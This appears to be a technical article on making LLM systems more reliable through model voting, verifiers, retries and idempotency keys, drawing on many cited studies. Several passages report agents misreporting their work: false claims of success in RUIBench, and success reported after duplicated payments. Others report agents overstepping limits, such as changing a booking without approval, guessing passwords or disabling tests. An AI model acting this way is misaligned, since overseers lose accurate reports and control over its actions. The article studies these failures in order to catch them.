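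On ten benchmarks, majority votes by these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, and the remaining questions had no majority. Cutting wrong answers by a tenth is a real gain for a developer who was going to pay for five models anyway, but it adds only about 0.05 nines.

Lowering the correlation between models' errors has a limited effect because models can also be wrong together by coincidence, which happens often when error rates are high. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted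 the same false claim about equally often, 8.9% of the time across families and 9.8% within them. With another way of reading the verdicts, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest followed from the models' individual error rates.

### When wrong answers scatter

Voting works much better when the models make different mistakes on the same question, because the right answer can then win without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right number 40% of the time and no single wrong number more than 5% of the time. In 25 samples, the right number appears about ten times and each wrong one about once at most, so the right one almost always wins. If the model instead gave the same wrong number 60% of the time, the vote would usually be wrong.

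For this reason, voting can suit calculations with many possible results. It suits multiple-choice questions less, since they have few wrong answers and often include a tempting one. Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, however, which raises the all-wrong rate. Even on these questions, a misunderstanding can lead every sample to the same wrong result, as the circle mistake did for the coding agents. A developer can check for this by counting how often the wrong answers match.

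### What a split vote tells

Disagreement among models is a useful warning even when voting adds little accuracy. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models use the same search results to decide 1,189 questions about whether some event had happened. The majority was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The majority was right 88.3% of the time when all three models agreed, but only 57.8% when they split two to one.

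A system can hand questions to people when its models disagree or don't state high confidence, which turns some silent errors into reported ones. Kota found that when the models agreed and stated high confidence, which they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. People would have to settle the other 53%.

Agreement alone is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In Kota's experiment, 11.7% of the unanimous answers were wrong. In Kohli's, all nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

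### Letting the models discuss

Some systems let the models read each other's answers and reconsider before the final vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* reports an accuracy of 76.1% after such a discussion, almost 7 points lower than when the models voted independently. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken models persuaded the others.

The counts of changed answers don't support this explanation. Only 88 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, but the difference in accuracy is about 80 questions. The models were already less accurate before the discussion began, since those that agreed from the start were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the independent vote. The different prompts used in the two setups may explain more of the gap than persuasion does.

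*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate and voting more fairly, because it gave both methods the same number of answers. Across 23 small models, three agents that debated for three rounds scored 3 to 7 points higher than a single agent on three of the four tasks. But a simple vote among nine independent samples did just as well, even though the debates corrected more errors than they introduced. Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams using a single model.

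Discussion also makes the final votes less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate improved the majority's accuracy only slightly, and it led to more unanimous wrong answers than having each model reconsider alone. The effective number of votes fell over the rounds. Agreement is therefore a better sign of correctness when the votes are recorded before the models see each other's answers.

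### Measuring before paying for a panel

One set of graded questions is enough to show whether a panel of models is worth trying. The questions should have the same format as the real work, because multiple-choice options can hide failures that the models share.

1. Run every candidate model on all the questions, and sample the best one several times.
2. Use half of the questions to choose the best single model and the members of the panel. Use the other half for the measurements below, since a model that came first on a test may partly have been lucky.
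3. Measure the error rate of the best single model, the error rate of the vote and the all-wrong rate.
4. Read the questions that every model got wrong. Of the five such questions in the Colombian benchmark, one depended on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Correct or remove faulty questions and measure again.
5. Divide the best model's error rate by the all-wrong rate. If the result is clearly below ten, no way of selecting among these models' answers can add a nine.
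6. If there is room for a gain, compare the vote with the best single model, and also with a vote among the same number of samples from that model. The panel has to beat both to justify the work of combining several models.

If the models are rarely all wrong but their vote is still no more accurate than the best model, the right answer is often present but outvoted. Adding voters is unlikely to help in that case, but a verifier that can recognize the right answer might.

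## Checking answers with a verifier

A vote selects the most common answer, so it rejects the correct answer whenever a wrong one is more common. A verifier judges each answer separately and can pick a right answer that only one candidate gave. On the Colombian law questions, a perfect verifier would have raised accuracy from the vote's 84.3% to 98.4%, with the remaining 1.6% being questions that every candidate got wrong. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, which limits the reliability of the whole system.

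### The ceiling

Suppose that a model gets one task right with probability p. The verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, its false acceptance rate. With p = 0.9, 900 out of 1,000 answers are right and 100 are wrong. If t = 1 and f = 0.1, the verifier accepts all 900 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so 900 of the 910 accepted answers are right, or 98.9%. In general:

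share of accepted answers that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

A system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Extra samples make acceptance more likely, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. The formula therefore gives the highest success rate that repeated sampling can reach on this task. In the example, three samples come within 0.1 percentage points of that rate.

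The table shows the error rate that remains with unlimited samples if the verifier accepts every right answer (t = 1).

| Success rate of one answer | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.0010% |

If the model is right with probability p = 0.9, cutting the verifier's false acceptance rate f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling on reliability from 98.9% to 99.9%. Each further nine requires cutting either f or the model's error rate by a factor of about ten.

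When q is small, the remaining error rate is about (f/t) × q, so the verifier adds about log₁₀(t/f) nines. The ratio f/t limits a verifier just as the common-cause share c limits a vote, where the remaining error rate is about cq.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that a verifier's false acceptances limit what resampling can achieve, however much computing power is used. They used the standard unit tests for two sets of short Python tasks as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much larger test suites. For several weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no number of samples could have let those models catch up. All of these models are now far behind the best, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

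### Better models can make tests less effective

A better model that cuts q tenfold adds a full nine only if f stays the same, and with a fixed set of tests f may rise. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed published answers and verdicts from seven benchmarks, 26 models and six kinds of verifier. On one set of Python problems, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest of 17 models but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so simple tests miss more of them. If f triples while q falls tenfold, the system gains only half a nine.

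This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Both studies report a "false positive rate", but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 31%. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the weak model submits many more wrong programs.

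Verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict are easier to adapt. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from the stronger of two models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so. A developer who changes the model should therefore measure f again and adjust the threshold.

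### Hard tasks lower the ceiling

The ceiling formula applies to one task at a time, so using p averaged over many tasks can be misleading. For example, two models might both be right 90% of the time and use a verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1. The first model has a 10% chance of error on every task, so unlimited sampling raises its accuracy to 98.9%. The second always fails on the same tenth of the tasks. On those tasks, it produces wrong answers until the verifier accepts one, so its accuracy stays at 90%.

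The second model does better if it stops after one attempt. At that point, the verifier rejects nine in ten of the model's wrong answers, and 98.9% of the accepted answers are right. Further attempts can only replace a rejection with a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on the Python tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a larger share of the programs the verifier accepted after that were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even if computing was free.

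### When more judges don't help

Developers often use language models as judges, and asking several judges seems an obvious way to reduce f. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one judge accepts right and wrong answers, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k judges. Iyengar proved that k judges lower the ceiling for a task when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Adding judges lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the judges are more likely to give. A majority of nine accepts a wrong answer about 10% of the time if each judge has a 30% chance of accepting it, and about 90% of the time if each has a 70% chance.

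Iyengar tested this on answers from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with verdicts from eight judges. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, so the rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

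The judges often accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected from independent judges with the same average acceptance rate.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verifier calls instead of one lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for right answers by 7%. This increased the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. No general rule for the number of judges would have been right for both tests, but a few hundred graded answers are enough to compare the two ratios.

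Even when extra judges help, they can use many more tokens for a small gain. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used model reviewers to assess candidate programs after running them. Using three reviewers instead of one raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8%, a gain of 0.04 nines, and took about 2.6 times as many tokens.

### What the verifier shares with the generator

A verifier is most useful when it doesn't share the mistakes of the generator, the model that produces the answers. The table lists common kinds of verifier, from those that share the fewest mistakes with the generator to those that share the most.

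| Verifier | What it shares with the generator | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Only the formal statement of the problem | The statement doesn't say what its author meant |
| Check of the final records | The written requirements | Nobody wrote down the requirement that the agent broke |
| Unit tests | The requirements, often with the same blind spots about unusual inputs | The program fails only on inputs outside the tests |
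| Another model | Much of its training data and many misconceptions | The mistake looks plausible to both models |
| The same model | All of its misconceptions | The model repeats the reasoning that produced the mistake |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. Its f is therefore practically zero for the statement as written, and unlimited sampling works as well as it can. Few tasks outside mathematics and formally specified software allow such a check.

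For agents that change bookings, payments or other records, the nearest equivalent is to inspect the records afterward. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a traveller it has added a quiet-room request when that field in the booking is still empty. ThinkingBox, a test environment with 507 simulated business tasks, compares the database after each run with the state specified for the task.

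*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how many failures weaker checks would miss. The data cover 121,680 runs by 12 models, and 79,853 of those runs failed.

| Check | Failed runs that it would accept |
|---|---|
| The agent finished with a message marked as final and asked no question | 85% |
| It also called a tool that changes records | 81% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67% |

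The last column is the false acceptance rate of each check. About 34% of runs succeeded. Even if the strictest of these checks accepted every successful run, it could raise that rate to at most 44% by the ceiling formula. The final database was wrong in 99% of the failed runs. In 43% of them, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and a check that covers only the requested change could miss it.

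Checking the order of the agent's tool calls works less well than checking the records. One agent may read the support ticket first and another may read the booking first, and both can finish the job correctly. A test that requires a fixed order rejects valid work, which lowers t.

A check of the records covers only what its developers specified. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a task in which an agent may not change a $1,450 hotel booking without a manager's approval. One model changed it anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. A check that tested only whether the traveller got the new room would have accepted all 15. In real use, nobody has prepared the correct final database in advance, so a developer has to write general conditions, such as "an approval exists" and "no other customer's record changed".

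Agents judge their own work badly. In *RUIBench* (2026), two coding agents controlled robots. Claude Code reported success in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 71%. A separate judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

A model can check its own work more effectively if it has to look at new evidence. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience with a tool was out of date. When agents used the tool in the old way and never read the result back, 183 of 184 runs failed. When they made the same mistake but read the result back, 94 of 97 runs succeeded, because the agents could see the error and correct it. The agents chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

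### Verifiers that models write

Writing a good verifier takes time, and many developers now ask a model to do it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects invalid ones. They ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

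The generated verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its verifiers accepted 67% of valid solutions (t) and 5% of invalid ones (f). If those averages held on every task, its verifiers would add about 1.1 nines.

However, the averages combine verifiers that reject every solution to their task with verifiers that accept some. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, the first group accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions. More sampling can't help with those tasks, because no answer ever passes.

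One such verifier had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless database query the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its verifier, but its sample solution also left out that query, and the test never showed a complete valid solution passing. When the same model writes both the verifier and its test, the two can easily share a mistake, as the programs in the coding-agent experiment shared the circle mistake.

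Verifiers in established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of defects in the original checks or answer keys. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

A few solutions from an independent source expose many of these faults. The verifier should accept a known correct solution and several permitted variations of it, and reject an empty answer and some realistic wrong ones. Estimating f takes longer, because a verifier that rejects 300 wrong answers in a row could still have an f of about 1%, and a model that is right 90% of the time has to produce about 3,000 answers to get 300 wrong ones.

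### Which votes to check first

When checking every answer is impractical, a system can take a vote first and check only some of the results. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows that checking the close votes, which seems the natural choice, can be worse than checking at random. The calculation assumes a verifier that errs 2% of the time and nine voters who answer yes-or-no questions and usually err 20% of the time. In a tenth of cases, the voters all rely on the same faulty evidence and err much more often.

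| | Voters err 80% of the time with faulty evidence | Voters err 90% of the time with faulty evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes checked | 26% | 24% |
| Errors without checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Errors with random checks | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Errors when checking close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Errors when checking the most valuable votes | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In the right-hand column, faulty evidence often leads all nine voters to the same wrong answer, so 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. In this case, checks on unanimous votes are the most valuable.

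These votes are calculated, and real panels may differ. In Kota's experiment with three models, 42% of split votes were wrong, compared with 12% of unanimous ones, so checking the split votes first would have made sense. A developer can decide which votes to check first by grading a sample at each margin and finding where the verifier would remove the most errors.

### Accuracy and the share delivered

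When a verifier rejects a wrong answer, it turns an error into an erasure, which is a failure that the system has detected. This helps if a person or another system can take over. If neither does, the user gets no answer, and rejecting a right answer adds a failure that wouldn't have happened without the verifier.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) reports a benchmark of six such safeguards. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not correct wrong ones. Fixed rules in ordinary code did better than paid models. The article recommends replacing generation with a direct lookup where possible, and improving the first extraction step before adding more checks, because that step limits how many usable records the system can deliver.

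With a single attempt, a verifier can't increase the share of all tasks that the system gets right, because that share is tp, which is never more than p. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. Without a verifier, a single attempt solved 32.5% of the tasks. When a model judged each repair and withheld those it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the verifier had withheld almost a quarter of the correct repairs. Strict checking makes more sense when the system can try again.

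The following example compares a lenient verifier (t = 0.99, f = 0.1) with a strict one (t = 0.8, f = 0.01). The model answers each of 1,000 questions once, with p = 0.9.

| | No verifier | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 900 | 891 | 720 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 90 | 99 |
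| Share delivered | 100% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of delivered answers | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The strict verifier adds almost a nine to the accuracy of delivered answers compared with the lenient one, but it withholds 171 more right answers. If a withheld answer does no harm, the strict verifier is better only when a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If people have to handle the withheld answers, they get 279 cases with the strict verifier and 99 with the lenient one.

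Any report should therefore give both accuracy and the share of attempts that returned an answer. Fronset, a company that runs its own benchmark of models, reports both for each task in *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026). GPT-6 Sol, for instance, scored 8.98 out of 10 at writing titles for publications but returned an answer in only 10% of attempts.

For the lenient verifier above, a complete report would read: "The system answered 90.1% of 1,000 questions, and 98.9% of its answers were right." To claim an added nine, a developer should compare both systems when they answer the same share of questions, since almost any system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest ones. The developer can estimate how many correct answers the verifier rejected by grading a random sample of the withheld answers.

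## Retrying after a failure

### What stopped Tandem's computers

A retry is a form of redundancy that takes few extra resources, because the system makes a second attempt only after the first has failed. It works if the cause of the failure has gone by then. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) investigates how often this is true. Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, whose machines duplicated their critical hardware, and he analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of them. After excluding new products with recurring problems and disks without a duplicate, he broke down the remaining 107 outages by cause.

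| Cause | Share of outages | Average time between such outages on one system |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, including maintenance | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | |

Redundancy had already dealt with most hardware faults. Gray estimated that about 50,000 had occurred and that fewer than one in 1,000 had interrupted service.

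Duplicate copies of a program contain the same bugs, but Gray argued that most faults left in mature software disappear on a second try. Programmers call these faults Heisenbugs, and call faults that recur every time Bohrbugs. Testing finds most Bohrbugs because they are easy to reproduce. The bugs that remain tend to appear only under rare conditions, such as full memory or two events in an unusual order.

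Tandem ran each critical program as a process pair, with a primary on one processor and a backup on another. Each process checked its inputs and results and stopped when it detected an error. When the primary stopped, the backup took over. If the primary and backup had executed the same instructions in lockstep, a bug would have stopped both.

In the simplest kind of process pair, the backup starts without any record of the unfinished work. Transactions solve this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The system can then undo a half-finished transaction and run it again from the original input.

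Gray's evidence for Heisenbugs came from the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. Only one of 132 software faults also stopped the backup, so retrying on the backup added 2.1 nines. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the faults they handled, a gain of only 0.6 nines.

*Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) later examined 200 failure reports on Tandem's operating system. Process pairs tolerated about 75% of the software faults that stopped a processor. In 40 cases the backup repeated the failed task successfully, and in 17 the same fault stopped the backup too. By that count, a retry worked about 70% of the time and added half a nine. Lee and Iyer doubted that a third process would help much, because a fault that stopped two could well stop a third.

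### Which failures go away

The same distinction applies to agents. A retry may get past a network timeout or an unlucky sample, but a misread instruction or missing knowledge usually causes the same failure again. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts the errors that an agent's tools report into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
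| Transient | The service is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the call, if that is safe |
| Fixable | A required field is empty | Correct the call and send it again |
| Unrecoverable | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

Models don't reliably choose the right action after a failure. After a transient error, five of six small and medium-sized open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. For calls that only read data, ordinary code can retry instead of the model.

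### How far repeated tries can go

If every task has the same error rate q and the tries are independent, k tries all fail with probability qᵏ. Each new try then adds as many nines as the first one gave. But suppose that a share s of the tasks always fails and each of the others fails with probability a. Then

share of tasks still failing after k tries = s + (1 − s) × aᵏ

The second term soon becomes negligible, so the curve flattens at s. In all three cases below, a single try fails 10% of the time.

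| Tries | No task always fails | 1% of tasks always fail | 5% of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

Retries can add at most log₁₀(q/s) nines, which is one nine if 1% of tasks always fail and 0.3 nines if 5% do. The ratio s/q limits retries just as the common-cause share c limits voting. The figures in the table are correct only if the system can identify a right answer, and a verifier that accepts wrong ones lowers the gain further.

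Each failure also makes it more likely that the task will always fail. Suppose 5% of tasks always fail, and the rest fail 5% of the time, independently on each try. A task that has failed once then has about a 50% chance of being one that always fails. After a second failure the chance is about 95%, so a third identical try will almost certainly fail too.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this curve for language models in *Large Language Monkeys* and popularized it as "coverage", the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. On a set of real software repairs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. If all the repairs had been equally hard, five samples would have solved 58% of them, but they solved about 30%.

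Iyengar used the same group's published samples to show how unequal difficulty produces such a gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeded on an average of 27% of its tries at 128 problems from the MATH test. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%, of them, but the real figure is 61%.

The main reason is that the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. If we treat those as impossible, the average solve rate on the other 84 is 41%, and ten tries at that rate would solve nearly all of them. This predicts a coverage of 65%, close to the real figure. But the 44 problems were not all impossible, since Brown and colleagues reached 98.4% coverage with 10,000 samples per problem, though few applications could pay for that many.

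The gap is just as clear in current models. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) had agents find and repair security flaws in real software. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers long programming tasks in which every step must be right. In both, each agent had four tries per task.

| Test and model | Solved in one try | Within four tries, if tasks were equally hard | Within four tries, measured |
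|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.8% | 79.2% |
| CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 98.4% | 72.8% |
| Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 55.9% | 31.9% |
| Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 34.7% | 27.5% |
| Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 54.3% | 24.6% |

On CWE-bench, three extra tries added 0.2 nines for Claude Opus 5.5. They would have added almost 1.5 if all the tasks had been equally difficult. GPT-6 Astra gained even less because its results were more consistent. It passed 138 of the 250 tasks on all four tries and failed 68 on all four, so retries could help on only 44.

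A short run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. An agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time. But two modified versions of the agent also failed 76 of those tasks in eight more runs, so the original agent probably couldn't solve most of the 83.

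### When a retry costs right answers

A system can retry only if something signals that the first attempt failed. After a crash, an error message or a failed test, there is usually no right answer for a retry to overwrite. A wrong answer that looks right gives no such signal, so the system needs a detector that flags suspicious answers. Some of the flagged answers will be right, and a retry can replace them with wrong ones.

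Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out how accurate the detector must be. Suppose it flags N answers, of which a share π are wrong. This share is the detector's precision. A retry repairs a fraction R of the flagged wrong answers and damages a fraction D of the flagged right ones. If the system replaces every flagged answer, the number of right answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

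The change is positive only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means that

π > D / (R + D)

Hegde tested this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (74.6%). At those rates, retrying breaks even when 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the detector's precision was 87.6%. The 540 retries produced a net gain of eight right answers, which could easily be chance.

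A perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 answers, or five percentage points, because repairs were rare. In two thirds of the wrong solutions, every equation was true, and the model had usually followed a wrong plan or misread the question. At most 16% of wrong solutions had a correct part before the first false equation. For the rest, a retry meant solving the whole question again, and the first failure had shown that the question was hard for the model. A current model would have different repair and damage rates, but the break-even condition would still apply.

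If a system retries every answer, π equals the model's error rate q. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new information, which lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because only 10.7% of its first answers were wrong, which was below the break-even precision of 13.5%.

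A more reliable model therefore has less to gain from reconsidering every answer. If it gets 1% of questions wrong and corrects 35% of those errors, reconsidering helps only if it makes fewer than 0.35% of its right answers wrong.

A model may not find the right answer even after being told that its first one was wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave models four-option questions and told them which of their answers were wrong. On the retry, most of the models did worse than a random choice among the other three options, which would be right a third of the time.

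### Return to a clean state

Before an agent retries, the software around it should undo the failed attempt's changes to files and records, the way a database rolls back a failed transaction. Otherwise the second attempt may build on half-finished work. It is less clear whether the software should also remove the failed attempt from the conversation.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that retrying fails because earlier mistakes raise the error rate of later attempts. Its main example is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks in one try and 81.2% within three, compared with the 98.6% expected if tasks were equally hard and attempts independent. But differences in task difficulty could also produce this shortfall. The paper cites another agent that started afresh on every try, so its earlier mistakes could not carry over, and it still solved only 49.5% of tasks within five tries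 instead of the expected 87%.

Other experiments don't support a general rule. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how agents failed but didn't make them succeed more often, although each condition had only 20 attempts. Woo and colleagues found that removing the failed call made Llama models much worse at deciding when to stop. The models avoided this problem when the call was kept and a message explained the error and the next step. On one benchmark, the added message raised success after visible errors by 10 to 14 points, but on another it made no measurable difference. Developers should therefore test both options on their own model.

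### Make actions safe to repeat

Suppose an agent sends a request to charge a customer's card, and the request times out. The payment service may never have received the request, may have made the charge and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. A second request is harmless in the first case but charges the customer twice in the other two.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the service's records before any retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows that this check can fail while the first request is still under way, because the records don't show that request yet. In 25,930 simulated runs, leading models almost always checked first. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the first request was still under way.

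Better checking cannot fully prevent duplicate actions. If the first request was lost, an agent must eventually send another to finish the job. But if the first was only delayed and arrives after the second, both take effect. Waiting before retrying helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out at most one request with each key, so repeating a request has no further effect. When Li made every service accept such keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

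*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that the same key cannot take effect twice, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect. The experiments also show why ordinary code, rather than a language model, should manage the keys. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also listed an invalid key as an "Alternative key string". When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key" instead, the model reused the valid one in only 10 of 40.

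Automatically retrying every failed request, as many software libraries do, is risky without keys. In Li's simulation, it cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. Users may not find out about the duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action.

### Change something, then stop

Tandem's backups often succeeded because they ran under slightly different conditions. Similarly, an agent that has failed twice in the same way needs something to change before it tries again, such as its information, its method or the model.

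An error message is often the easiest new information to get for a retry. In *CIPHER* (2026), a data-analysis system passed each failed piece of code to an editor for repair. On one test, 59.7% of the steps ran on the first attempt. If every attempt had been independent and succeeded at that rate, 6.5% of the steps would still have failed after three attempts, but at most 1% did. These figures count code that runs, which is easier to achieve than code that gives the right result.

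A different model can help if it fails on different tasks. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks within four tries. Together with Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, it solved 226, which reduced the number of unsolved tasks from 52 to 24. The three agents had twelve tries between them, so some of that gain may come from the extra tries. Changing the model doesn't always help much. In Iyengar's analysis of the MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, so both struggled with largely the same problems.

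A cap on attempts prevents endless retries of tasks that always fail. CIPHER caps attempts at three because almost no step succeeded after the third. The right number depends on where the measured cumulative success rate levels off and on the resources each attempt uses.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not finish without outside help, for example because the files were read-only. In 98.6% of runs, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this, but about a third still used all 80 steps they were allowed. Some guessed passwords or disabled tests. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7%. However, 35.7% of the resulting reports only partly described the agent's progress, so whoever took over might have to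 redo some of the work.

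## Placing the checks in a long task

A developer can apply a vote, a verifier or a retry either once to the finished task or separately to each step. On a long task, where the checks are placed can matter more than how many there are.

### Why a vote at the end comes too late

If a task has 1,000 steps and each fails independently 1% of the time, only about one complete attempt in 23,000 is free of errors. Taking a vote among 100 complete attempts would use 100,000 steps and probably not find the right answer, because all 100 are likely to be wrong, mostly in different ways. Running each step three times and taking a majority vote before moving on uses only 3,000 steps. This cuts the error rate per step to about 0.03%, so the whole task succeeds 74% of the time.

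Voting after each step corrects errors before later steps build on them, as voters between the stages of a circuit do. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this effect in a chain of agents that passed numbers to one another. The experimenters planted wrong numbers and used a program to check for them.

| Position of the check | Planted errors that survived |
|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% |
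| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| After every agent | 16.2% |

The comparison puts the final check at a disadvantage because there was no later agent to correct any error it reported. Early checks were also limited, since in a third of the cases where they stepped in, the next agent dropped the wrong number but didn't use the correction.

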